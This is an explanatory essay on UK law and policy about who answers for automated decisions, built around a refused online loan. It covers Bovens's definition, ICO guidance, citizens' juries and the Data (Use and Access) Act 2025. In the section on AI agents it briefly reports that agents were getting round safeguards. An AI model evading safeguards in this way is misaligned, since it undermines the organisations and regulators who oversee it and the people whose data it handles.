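# Can accountability for automated decisions rest on the people and organisations behind an AI system, without explanations from the system?

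## What accountability for an automated decision involves

Banks, employers, insurers and public bodies use computer models to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. These models take in data about a person and return an output, such as a prediction that the person will repay a loan. Accountability for these decisions concerns who has to explain and defend them, to whom, and what can follow if the defence is poor. Lawyers, philosophers, regulators and computer scientists don't all use the word "accountability" in the same way.

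A hypothetical online lender offers personal loans using a credit model it bought from a vendor. The model turns an applicant's details into a score, the score falls below the lender's cut-off, and the website refuses the loan within seconds. No employee looks at the application. The applicant wants to know who is accountable for the decision, why the lender refused her, and how she can get it to change the decision.

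An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If the lender gives her the address of a complaints department, she knows who answers for the decision, but not why the lender refused. If it gives her a list of the facts that lowered her score, she knows part of the reason, but not who could overrule the refusal. A manager could reverse the refusal and apologise without anybody finding out why the model scored her so low. The worst reply answers none of the three questions. *Experiential AI* (Hemment, Aylett and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for artists and scientists to work together on making algorithms understandable, notes that people who challenge an automated decision often hear only that it's what the computer says.

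### Bovens's definition

Much of the recent writing on AI and accountability starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, wrote with European Union institutions in mind. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

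The actor is whoever must give the account, either a single official or a whole organisation. Bovens points out that courts and regulators often turn to the organisation because many people contribute to a decision, and this way they needn't first work out which employee did what. In the loan case the obvious actor is the lender. The model cannot be the actor, because it cannot be fined and cannot feel obliged to come forward, which Bovens sets as a condition. People still treat models as accountable persons. According to *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the reasons that language models give for their outputs, the growing habit of seeing AI systems as human-like encourages users to do so.

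The forum is whoever can demand the account. Bovens's examples include superiors, journalists, parliaments, courts and audit offices. The applicant is also a forum, but a weak one, because she can ask questions and think badly of the lender but can do little to it by herself. Bovens had a similar doubt about accountability to clients and interest groups, who often lack any power to judge or sanction. The applicant's complaint is effective mainly because stronger forums, such as a court or a regulator, can act on it.

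The account itself must both explain and justify the decision. The lender can explain the refusal by saying that her score fell below the cut-off, but to justify it, the lender would have to defend using this model, with this cut-off, on people like her. It must also give this account to a particular forum, whether it wants to or not. A web page about the lender's commitment to responsible AI doesn't qualify, since Bovens rules out propaganda and information for the public at large. He doesn't consider transparency enough either, because open files don't guarantee that any forum will examine them.

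The forum must be able to question the account and judge the conduct, and consequences must be possible. Bovens requires only the possibility of sanctions, which he argues separates being answerable from giving information as a courtesy. He prefers the word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries can't formally punish anyone but still win redress for people. A forum may also be able to block or amend a decision, which is probably what the applicant cares about most. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds standards for judging the conduct, which Bovens leaves implicit. Without them, the lender could answer all the applicant's questions and nobody could tell whether the answers were good enough.

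The definition already includes explaining, so anyone who accepts it must agree that an accountable lender has to explain something. The remaining disagreement is over who must explain what. The definition leaves room for it because it requires the actor to explain its own *conduct*. Buying the model, choosing the cut-off and letting the website act on the score are clearly the lender's conduct. Bovens had no reason in 2007 to address whether the route from her data to her score is the lender's conduct too.

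### Causation, responsibility and liability

The model's score caused the refusal, in the sense that she would have had the loan with a higher score, but that doesn't make the model answerable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes up a comparison its co-author Helen Nissenbaum made in 1996 between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the harm but has no intentions.

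Moral responsibility, in the sense of blame, takes more than causation. On the account that Cooper and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person is to blame for a harm when they caused it by acting faultily. Accountability can reach further than blame. An actor may have to answer because it has deep pockets, or is able to give explanations, or sits at the top of a hierarchy, and so a chief executive who has never seen the credit model may still have to defend it to a regulator. In the other direction the link is tight: being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone accountable for it. (Some philosophers think AI systems can cause harms for which nobody meets the conditions of blame, and call this a responsibility gap.)

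Legal liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, is one of the consequences an actor may face. The model can't be held liable. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. The final statement followed in July 2026. SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) that the Taskforce concluded that existing law, such as contract and negligence, can largely deal with harm from AI.

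Liability is still distinct from accountability. Lenders are free to reject most applicants for most reasons, so an applicant may have no claim for damages even though the lender owes her an account of its decision. A lender can also settle a claim without disclosing what went wrong. Usage varies, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a research overview, treats liability as a part of accountability, and responsibility as a set of duties defined in advance. However the terms are defined, a lender that would have to pay damages has not necessarily explained its decision.

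### Who decided, and on whose behalf

The refusal was an automated decision because no employee looked at the application. It would have been an AI-assisted decision if the website had passed the score to a loan officer, who considered it alongside the applicant's payslips and her reason for a missed payment before refusing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a similar distinction in *Definitions*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. It describes a range from an organisation acting on the output with no human involvement or oversight to a person considering the output with other information before deciding.

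UK law draws the line in a slightly different place. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so it is still solely automated if an officer clicks "confirm" on every score. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO expects the human to review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data. Spot checks aren't enough, and designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

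The same draft gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision significant enough for the rules to apply. The applicant can therefore expect information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention if she wants it, and a way to contest the result.

Real lending can be harder to classify. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The lender weighs the score with other factors and makes the final decision, but a low score usually means a refusal. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly on" it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, adds in its 2024 paper on automated decisions (CIPL) that SCHUFA was better placed than the lender to provide meaningful information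 about the score. One company turned the applicant away, while a different company understood the score. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, but the facts are very close to the loan case.

Data protection law assigns roles to pairs of companies like this. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. A company's role depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it, as the ICO explains in *A guide to controllers and processors*. One company can also hold both roles. In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* the ICO gives the example of a provider that trains its own model and sells predictions to clients. The provider is probably a controller when it trains the model. When it scores a case for a client, the client is more likely to be the controller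 and the provider a processor.

Under that arrangement, the lender is the controller for the refusal. Individuals and the ICO can take action against either company for breaching its own obligations, but the lender has the heavier duties and is also responsible for the vendor's compliance. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* the ICO warns that choosing a service poorly designed for people's rights does not remove or change the controller's obligations. The applicant can therefore get a fairly firm legal answer about who is accountable, at least when the roles are this clear.

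Data protection law uses "accountability" in a narrower sense than Bovens does. Its "accountability principle" makes the controller responsible for complying with that law and for demonstrating that it complies. A lender might satisfy the regulator on that principle with extensive documentation that the applicant never sees.

### Explanations from the system and explanations about it

Her question about *why* is harder, partly because "explanation" covers two quite different things. A system explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, drawn from the model itself or from a tool that someone applies to it. The main kinds are these:

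- Some models are simple enough to read. A scorecard that adds and subtracts points for each fact about an applicant, or a short tree of yes-or-no rules, is its own explanation, and a patient reader can follow it from her data to her score.
- Feature attribution suits models that nobody can read in this way. A tool estimates how much each input, such as her income or her existing debts, pushed the score up or down.
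- A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result: with less card debt, she would have got the loan.
- A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write out its reasons when someone asks. It generates those sentences much as it generates any other text, so they can read like a person's reasons whether or not they match what produced the output.

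Organisations could use only models that people can read, but these simpler models may predict less accurately, as Hemment and colleagues note. Many more complex models rely on correlations that David Leslie's guidance for the public sector, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), describes as beyond human-scale reasoning.

An explanation that people give *about* a system contains different information. The lender's head of credit could say why the lender bought this model, on whom the vendor tested it, how often it is wrong, why the cut-off is where it is, and who can overrule it. No attribution tool will produce any of that, because those facts are in records and in people's heads, not in the model. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping around algorithms, argues that any record can support accountability in Bovens's sense if it helps someone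 give an account to a forum. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of explanation. It uses explanation "in the accountability sense" for the test evidence that an organisation deploying a system owes to a forum, and leaves attribution to a separate paper.

People are not always able to give this sort of explanation either. In *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, Yiannis Kanellopoulos (2018) questioned a large financial institution about an algorithm that sorted users of its web and mobile platform by digital literacy. The institution had full control of the data and had picked techniques that are easier to explain than a neural network. Yet it had no benchmark for checking whether the results were valid, no formal process for users whom the algorithm harmed, and nobody whose job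 was to make sure the algorithm worked. This is one institution and a low-stakes use, but the institution had created the algorithm itself. A lender that buys its model from a vendor presumably starts with less knowledge.

An organisation can also use what it learns about a system's workings when it explains a decision to the person affected. *Part 2: Explaining AI in practice*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, describes tools that extract elements of how a "black box" model works, meaning one whose inner steps people cannot follow. The explanation to the person still comes from the organisation. The ICO holds that where people would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker, they should "expect an explanation from those accountable for an AI system".

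Opinions differ on how much those people must be able to say about the score itself. One view is that the lender and its people must answer for the refusal whether or not anyone can get an explanation from the model. A second is that the lender cannot justify the refusal to the applicant unless it can show how the system arrived at her score. A third is that the lender must provide records, tests and audits good enough for an outsider to check how it chose, ran and corrected the system, and that explanations of the model cannot replace them.

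## What the UK Information Commissioner's guidance requires

The ICO's remark that people should expect an explanation from those accountable for an AI system comes from *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), its guide with The Alan Turing Institute for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The rest of the guide makes it hard to read the remark as support for the view that the lender must answer for the refusal whether or not anyone can explain the model, although the remark alone seems to favour that view.

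### Origin and legal status

In October 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review of how to grow the UK's AI industry. To get more organisations to use AI, they recommended, among other things, that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government gave the two bodies that task in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018. The guide therefore had an economic purpose from the start, as well as the purpose of protecting the people affected.

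The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the web edition of the guidance's opening part, describes the guidance as practical advice, not a statutory code. A lender therefore doesn't break the law merely by departing from the advice, but it may well do so by neglecting the legal duties behind it. The ICO can respond to a breach with compulsory audits, fines, and orders to stop processing personal data.

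In 2020 the main duties came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK later kept in its own version. When an organisation made a decision with serious effects and no human involvement, the GDPR entitled the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". One of its recitals, which are non-binding introductory passages that help with interpretation, also mentions an explanation of the particular decision. The ICO and the Turing read the right to an explanation as implicit in the binding articles. This reading is open to dispute because, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, legislators removed that right from the binding articles during drafting.

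For AI-assisted decisions, the guide relies on the GDPR's general principles. An organisation is unlikely to count as transparent if it isn't open with people about how and why it reached a decision, and a decision is unlikely to count as fair if it comes without any explanation. The ICO and the Turing conclude that organisations are legally expected to give an explanation in either case.

### What two citizens' juries preferred

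The two bodies found little research on what people want from explanations of AI decisions, so in February 2019 the ICO and a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries. A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public for several days to question expert witnesses, discuss a policy problem and reach a reasoned view. These juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

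According to van der Veer and colleagues, the organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants, 18 for a jury in Manchester and 18 for one in Coventry. The jurors roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and each received £500 for five days. One witness argued for accuracy and another for explanations, while others covered the law and the trade-off between the two. Three independent people checked the materials for bias.

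The jurors then compared three imaginary systems in four settings. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives the figures that they worked with. An expert system, which applies rules written by specialists, was 75% accurate and came with a full explanation. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 85% accurate with a partial explanation. A deep learning system, built from a large neural network, was 95% accurate and came with no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

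| Setting | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two healthcare settings, nearly all the jurors chose accuracy over an explanation. In the other two settings, about three quarters accepted a less accurate system to get at least a partial explanation.

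Jurors reasoned that a stroke patient needs the right diagnosis quickly and can't change the facts behind it. One group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. A rejected job applicant, however, can use an explanation to improve or to dispute the rejection. Jurors also wanted proof that the recruitment and criminal justice systems weren't biased.

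Each jury had only 18 people, and the result for the recruitment scenario varied between them. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. The researchers also picked the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so the levels don't describe real products. Some experts reject the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, arguing that there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. The organisers knew this but kept the trade-off to find out how much jurors valued explanations.

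Jurors could not choose an accountable person in place of an explanation from the system, which is the vote's larger limitation for the dispute about accountability. A juror who chose the deep learning system for stroke diagnosis might have been content with a doctor who took responsibility for the result, or might not have cared about having either an explanation or a responsible doctor. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggest that people who would forgo a complex explanation may still want another kind, such as information on how the system was tested.

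None of the four settings involved a loan. A credit decision is probably more like recruitment than kidney matching, because it draws on a person's behaviour, which she can change, and because she may suspect bias.

Most jurors thought explanations were less important where a human decision-maker wouldn't usually give one, and only one juror wanted AI decisions explained in such cases. HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary from a health research centre involved in the project, reports the same majority view. The wording of the ICO's later guide is close to this finding, since its remark about "those accountable" applies where a person would have expected an explanation from a human.

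In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing also held three roundtables, one with data scientists, one with senior executives, and one with lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. Executives suspected that some organisations cited technical difficulty when the real obstacle was cost. They also found it hard to say who in their own organisations was responsible for AI decisions. Some organisations left it to the legal and compliance departments, some spread it across the organisation, and others hadn't yet assigned it to anyone. Responsibility was even harder to assign when an organisation had bought its system off the shelf. A few roundtables can't show how common this was, but it is a problem for the view that accountability can rest on people, because some organisations didn't know who was responsible.

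### The passage on accountability

In the guide's chapter of definitions, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute explain how an AI-assisted decision differs from one that a human makes alone. One key difference, they say, is whom a person can hold accountable. The person affected by a human decision knows whom to ask for the reasons, but this "can be less clear" when an AI system is involved.

They respond by calling for "no loss of accountability" when an AI system makes or helps make a decision. Their next sentence is the remark about those accountable for the system.

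Both sentences concern who must answer. They do not specify what the explanation must contain, or excuse the organisation from finding out why the model produced its output. If anything, the "no loss" standard suggests that the organisation should find out. A loan officer who refused an applicant in person could have told her why. If the lender's head of credit accepts full responsibility for an automated refusal but does not know why the applicant's score was so low, she has lost the explanation that the loan officer could have given her.

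That comparison is too generous to the loan officer. Some participants at the roundtables argued that people tend to give explanations that make themselves look good, whether or not these match how they decided. Others thought it unreasonable to expect more detail about AI decisions than people accept about human ones. The guide doesn't settle this disagreement, but it requires explanations of AI decisions to be truthful.

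Under the guidance, people cannot hold AI systems "directly accountable" for what they do, so an organisation must answer to its own staff, to outside bodies such as regulators, and to the individuals it makes decisions about. This is broader than the accountability principle in data protection law, because a lender, for example, must answer to the loan applicant as well as to the regulator.

The consultation draft, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (December 2019), contains almost the same passage. The draft's version opens "Individuals should not lose accountability", which is clumsier than the final wording but clearer about who stands to lose. The sentence about those accountable for an AI system is identical in both.

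Some of the other changes matter more:

- In the draft it was vital that people "can gain an understanding" of the reasons for a decision. In the final guide it is vital that they "understand" them. A lender could have met the draft wording by putting the reasons somewhere an applicant could find them, while the final wording calls for reasons that she can actually follow.
- The draft defined an impact explanation as an account of the effects that a system has or may have. The final summary defines it as the steps that an organisation takes to consider and monitor those effects, which moves attention from the result to the organisation's conduct.
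- The final guide divides every explanation into a part about process and a part about outcome. The first part of the draft, where the types of explanation are set out, has no such division.

### Six types of explanation

A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice when it designed and used a system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision. According to the guidance, the main aim of explaining is to justify a result to the person it affects. To do this, the organisation has to both show that the people behind the system acted responsibly and make the reasoning behind the outcome clear.

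The guide has six types of explanation. Applied to the refused loan, they would look roughly like this:

| Type | What the lender explains about its process | What the lender explains about this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How it chose a model that people can interpret, and how it obtains reasons from the model | Which facts counted most, in plain language, and how they apply to her circumstances |
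| Responsibility | Who does what at each stage, and who is ultimately accountable | Strictly nothing, though it should tell her how to get a human review |
| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and how it checked their quality | Which data about her it used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | How it looked for bias and reduced it, with test results | Whether similar applicants got the same result |
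| Safety and performance | How it measures and monitors accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | That the system was working properly when it scored her |
| Impact | How it considered the effects on people and society, and how it will monitor them | What the refusal means for her, and what might have led to a better result |

An organisation doesn't have to give everyone all six types of explanation. It chooses among them according to the sector, the effect on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. In an emergency, for example, people may mostly want to know that a system is safe and what happens next. Even for low-stakes uses such as product recommendations, the organisation should at least explain the basic rationale and who is responsible.

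Loans are well above that minimum. The guide uses a bank loan to show why people want reasons. A customer who knows the reasons for a decision may change her spending to get a different decision in future. The guide also says that mortgage applicants will expect reasons that match established lending standards.

A lender with good records could complete most of the process column without examining how the model treated this applicant. The outcome column is harder to complete. The rationale depends on the model, and the fairness explanation may too, because the guide suggests testing whether an applicant with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have got the same decision. The impact explanation can also include a counterfactual. The lender could produce both counterfactuals by running the model again on altered data, without understanding its inner workings, but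 the vendor would have to allow this.

The guide accepts that no organisation can promise that a prediction about one person is correct. The lender can tell the applicant how often the model is right across many applicants, state the uncertainty, and confirm that nothing malfunctioned when the model scored her, but she still won't know whether she would have repaid the loan.

### The responsibility explanation

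The responsibility explanation is the type closest to the view that accountable people are enough. It identifies the roles involved in developing and running the system, including any human part in the decision, and describes broadly what each role does and why it matters. The explanation should also state who has overall responsibility and, if the organisation bought the system or parts of it, include information about the suppliers.

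The organisation may need to show who is accountable at every stage, from setting the system's goals to delivering the explanation, and define how it will hold each of those people accountable. This is the closest the responsibility explanation comes to the consequences that Bovens requires, and organisations can decide what those consequences are.

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute call the responsibility explanation, in a strict sense, "entirely process-based", because it concerns how an organisation governs the design and use of a system. A lender could send the same responsibility explanation to everyone it refused in a given month, and it would not tell any of them why they were refused.

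The explanation must be useful to someone who wants to object, so a complaints address alone wouldn't be enough. The lender should tell the applicant how to request a human review, whom to contact, how long the review will take, what the reviewer will consider, and how the reviewer will present the new decision and the reasons for it.

The lender can give the applicant a direct way to contact the role or team responsible for the review, without naming anyone. This is sensible because employees leave, and a named junior employee could be blamed for a model they had no part in choosing. However, the contact given for a team may be only a shared inbox. Elsewhere the guide calls for a designated and capable human point of contact, which is meant to prevent this.

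Under the guidance, a review should involve someone who "implemented the decision" by using the system's statistical results to reach a conclusion about the person. This instruction fits the loan case badly. When a website refuses a loan automatically, no employee has done this. If a loan officer made the decision with the help of a score, that officer would take part in the review. The officer knows the case well but has a reason to defend the original decision.

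The guide presents the responsibility explanation as a complement to the others. People may want to challenge a decision because of what they learned from a rationale or fairness explanation, and the responsibility explanation gives them the contact details to do so. An applicant who receives only those details can still ask for a review, but she has to guess what to object to.

### The lender must still find out how the model decided

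The guide calls it "vital" that people understand the reasons behind an automated or AI-assisted decision, so that they can judge whether the reasoning was sound and make a coherent argument if they want to challenge the decision. To give a rationale explanation, an organisation needs to know how its algorithm works, including which features of the data mattered most and how the model turned them into an output.

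A lender that buys its system still has this duty. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, in the third part of the guide, gives the controller primary responsibility for ensuring that a bought system can produce an appropriate explanation. The lender must understand how the system works and how to get meaningful information out of it. If an off-the-shelf product can't produce explanations of its results, the lender may need to run another model alongside it to explain them.

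The same chapter spreads the work across the organisation. A product manager sets the requirements for explanations and should assure senior managers that the system meets them. Developers build and test the model so that they can extract explanations from it. Staff who use the output combine it with other evidence, and the vendor should train them well enough to do so. Compliance staff who deal with a complaint need to understand in more detail how the organisation reached the decision, and they need training in how to explain it.

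This arrangement shows that the guide doesn't treat human accountability and system explanations as alternatives. A compliance officer explains the refusal to the applicant, but the officer's knowledge of the score comes from the model or from a tool applied to it. Without that information, the officer can still apologise, describe the lender's testing, or arrange a new decision, but can't give the reasons that the guide calls vital.

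The guide allows organisations to give less than a full explanation in some cases. An organisation that looks for fraud may withhold details that would help people evade detection. An organisation can also limit details such as the weight of each feature for commercial reasons, if it justifies and documents the choice. Organisations aren't expected to publish source code. If the rationale for a decision is especially complex, they can reassure people with evidence about safety and fairness instead of explaining the rationale in depth. Some people may also prefer to have an expert, such as a doctor, review the rationale for them.

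Even in these cases, somebody usually has to know the reasons for the decision. The doctor can't review a rationale that nobody has extracted, and an organisation can't responsibly decide which details to withhold if it doesn't have them. Only evidence of safety and fairness comes close to replacing the reasons, and the guide offers it mainly as a way to build trust in difficult cases.

The guide therefore makes people responsible for explaining decisions, but they still need to know how the system made them. This conclusion has limited legal force because much of the guide is good practice rather than legal requirement. The guide also dates from 2020 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as past loans that customers did or didn't repay. It covers the lender's credit model well, but is less suited to systems that write text or choose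 their own actions.

### The 2025 Act and its four safeguards

Parliament has since changed part of the law on which the guide depends, and the ICO has marked the chapter on organisational roles as under review. The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox, the ICO describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules aren't retroactive, so they don't cover a refusal from January 2026.

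Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as in credit scoring.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate these decisions only in certain cases, for instance with the person's explicit consent. The limits don't apply to an ordinary credit model that doesn't use such data.

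Article 22C gives the applicant four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

The words "explanation", "reasons" and "logic" don't appear in that list. "Information about decisions" could mean a full account of why the lender refused, but a lender that wants to disclose as little as possible might claim that a notice of the refusal is enough. The best reply comes from the ICO and the Turing, which argued in 2020, under the old law, that an organisation needs to be able to explain an automated decision because otherwise people can't use their rights to give their view and contest it. The new Act keeps both rights, so the argument still applies.

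The Act doesn't define human intervention here either. Its separate rules for law enforcement are more precise about reconsidering decisions. When the police withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Article 22C doesn't explicitly require that the human who intervenes in a loan refusal be able to change it, although it's hard to see what use the intervention would be otherwise.

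Article 22D lets the Secretary of State fill some of these gaps through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The regulations can set out what counts as meaningful human involvement, add further safeguards, and rule that certain measures don't satisfy Article 22C. Ministers could use them to require reasons for every refusal, but they could also treat fairly limited human involvement as meaningful, which would take the decisions concerned out of Article 22C.

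While the Act was still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that, except where sensitive data is used, the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The charity also warned that Parliament might miss a chance to clarify the safeguards. The vague wording of Article 22C gives that warning some support.

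The change matters if accountability is to rest on people. Under the old law, a human was by default supposed to take part before a significant decision took effect. Now the lender can refuse the applicant using only its model, and a human may get involved only afterwards, if she asks. More therefore depends on whether she learns enough to know that asking is worthwhile.

The safeguards also cover fewer decisions than the 2020 guide. Article 22C doesn't apply if a loan officer has a meaningful say in the refusal, whereas the guide calls for an explanation whether or not a human took part.

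### The 2026 draft and the code still to come

The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft on 31 March. The draft applies to organisations that buy their systems as well as those that build them. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which makes it harder for an organisation to argue that its system merely produces a score.

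A new section of the draft covers each of the four safeguards in turn. The draft also distinguishes the information an organisation must give under the safeguards from what it must give under the right to be informed and the right of access. The applicant can therefore rely on more than the short phrase in Article 22C when she asks the lender about its decision.

Human *intervention* is a safeguard for people who, like the refused applicant, have already received an automated decision. It differs from meaningful human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect and stops it from being solely automated.

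The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). In July the ICO still listed the update as in development, and it does not appear to have published a final version since. It plans to withdraw the previous version when it finishes the new one.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). The firm expected the code later in 2026. The draft guidance will inform parts of it, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). The code still seems to have been pending in early November, since the specialist journal Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report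 November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. The code could give some of the advice on explanations a firmer legal footing than the 2020 guide had.

The Information Commission, which will issue the code, took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator's role and powers are the same as before, but a board now holds the powers that used to belong to a single commissioner. Much of the press still calls it the ICO.

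### AI agents

In May 2026 the ICO (2026) also included dedicated guidance on AI agents in its plans for the following twelve months. AI agents carry out tasks with limited supervision and choose many of the steps themselves.

On 8 October Richard Nevinson, the regulator's director of technology regulation, gave its position in a phrase that Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes: "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when the technology acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, summarises the warning. The regulator had contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards. It also opened a call for evidence on agents and data protection, with a deadline of 20 November,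 according to the technology adviser Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

The October statement is more definite about who is responsible for an agent than about what they must be able to explain. If the lender replaced its credit model with an agent that chose which records to consult about each applicant, the lender would be just as responsible for a refusal as before, and its responsibility explanation would hardly change. But its rationale explanation would now have to cover which records the agent consulted and how they affected the result, both of which could differ from one applicant to the next.

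## The case for resting accountability on people and organisations

The regulator applied an older idea to a new product when it warned that a company answers for its AI agents, however freely they act. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, has argued for years that the people who build and run an AI system must answer for what it does, and that its complexity doesn't excuse them. Other writers have added arguments about how little human decision-makers can explain, about accuracy, and about the damage that explanations can do. Together these make a good case that the lender can account for the refusal even if nobody can say how the model reached the applicant's score. Few of these writers go quite that far, and one of them wouldn't let the lender use an opaque model at all.

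### Only people and organisations have something to lose

A fine costs the lender's owners money and may get a manager fired, so they have a reason to avoid the next one. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued that the law deters people because they suffer when they lose status, liberty or property. She saw no way to build an AI system that would respond to those losses as a person does. A developer could train a credit model to avoid whatever led to a fine, but the developer would be the one responding to the fine.

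*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) applies this argument to government offices. An office can hold officials to its rules because they want promotion and fear prison. Anyone who takes part in a system of accountability must respond to penalties in this way.

Accountability also has to provide compensation for people who are harmed, and a model has no money to pay it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) points out that the companies that design decision-making systems often have the most assets and profit from the systems' use. They are therefore well placed to pay. Reform also depends on people, who have to notice that a model keeps making the same mistake, decide to correct it, pay for the work and retrain the model.

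A company can't suffer either, but the people who own it, run it and speak for it in court lose something when the company loses. A model with its own legal rights and duties might have nobody who would share its losses.

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson opposed the idea that year in a paper with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. She still recommends that paper, and in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026) she adds that giving responsibility to anything so easy to manufacture and copy would only give more power to those with capital.

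A group of states created the International Tin Council as a separate legal entity, and it ran up large debts while trying to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council couldn't pay, and the House of Lords refused to make the member states pay instead. A lender could try to limit its liability in a similar way by registering its credit model as a legal person with £10,000 in the bank. Twenty successful claims of £500 would empty the account, and later claimants would have nobody to sue. Bryson called AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". Air Canada made a crude attempt at the same thing in *Moffatt v Air Canada* when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

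Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, and English law is already consistent with Bryson's position. But this only settles who must answer for a decision. Someone can accept all of it and still think the lender can't answer properly without an explanation of the score.

### Human decision-makers are opaque too

A loan officer who refuses an applicant may have to give reasons, but does not have to show how their brain produced the decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people who demand to see the inner workings of a model apply a double standard.

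Zerilli and colleagues begin with evidence that much human judgement relies on hunches and first impressions, and that people often mistake their own motives and are good at inventing reasons afterwards. Even judges seem to react to prejudicial publicity much as jurors do. They also quote a researcher who thinks a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. A credit checker influenced by the stubble would presumably explain the decision by citing the applicant's income.

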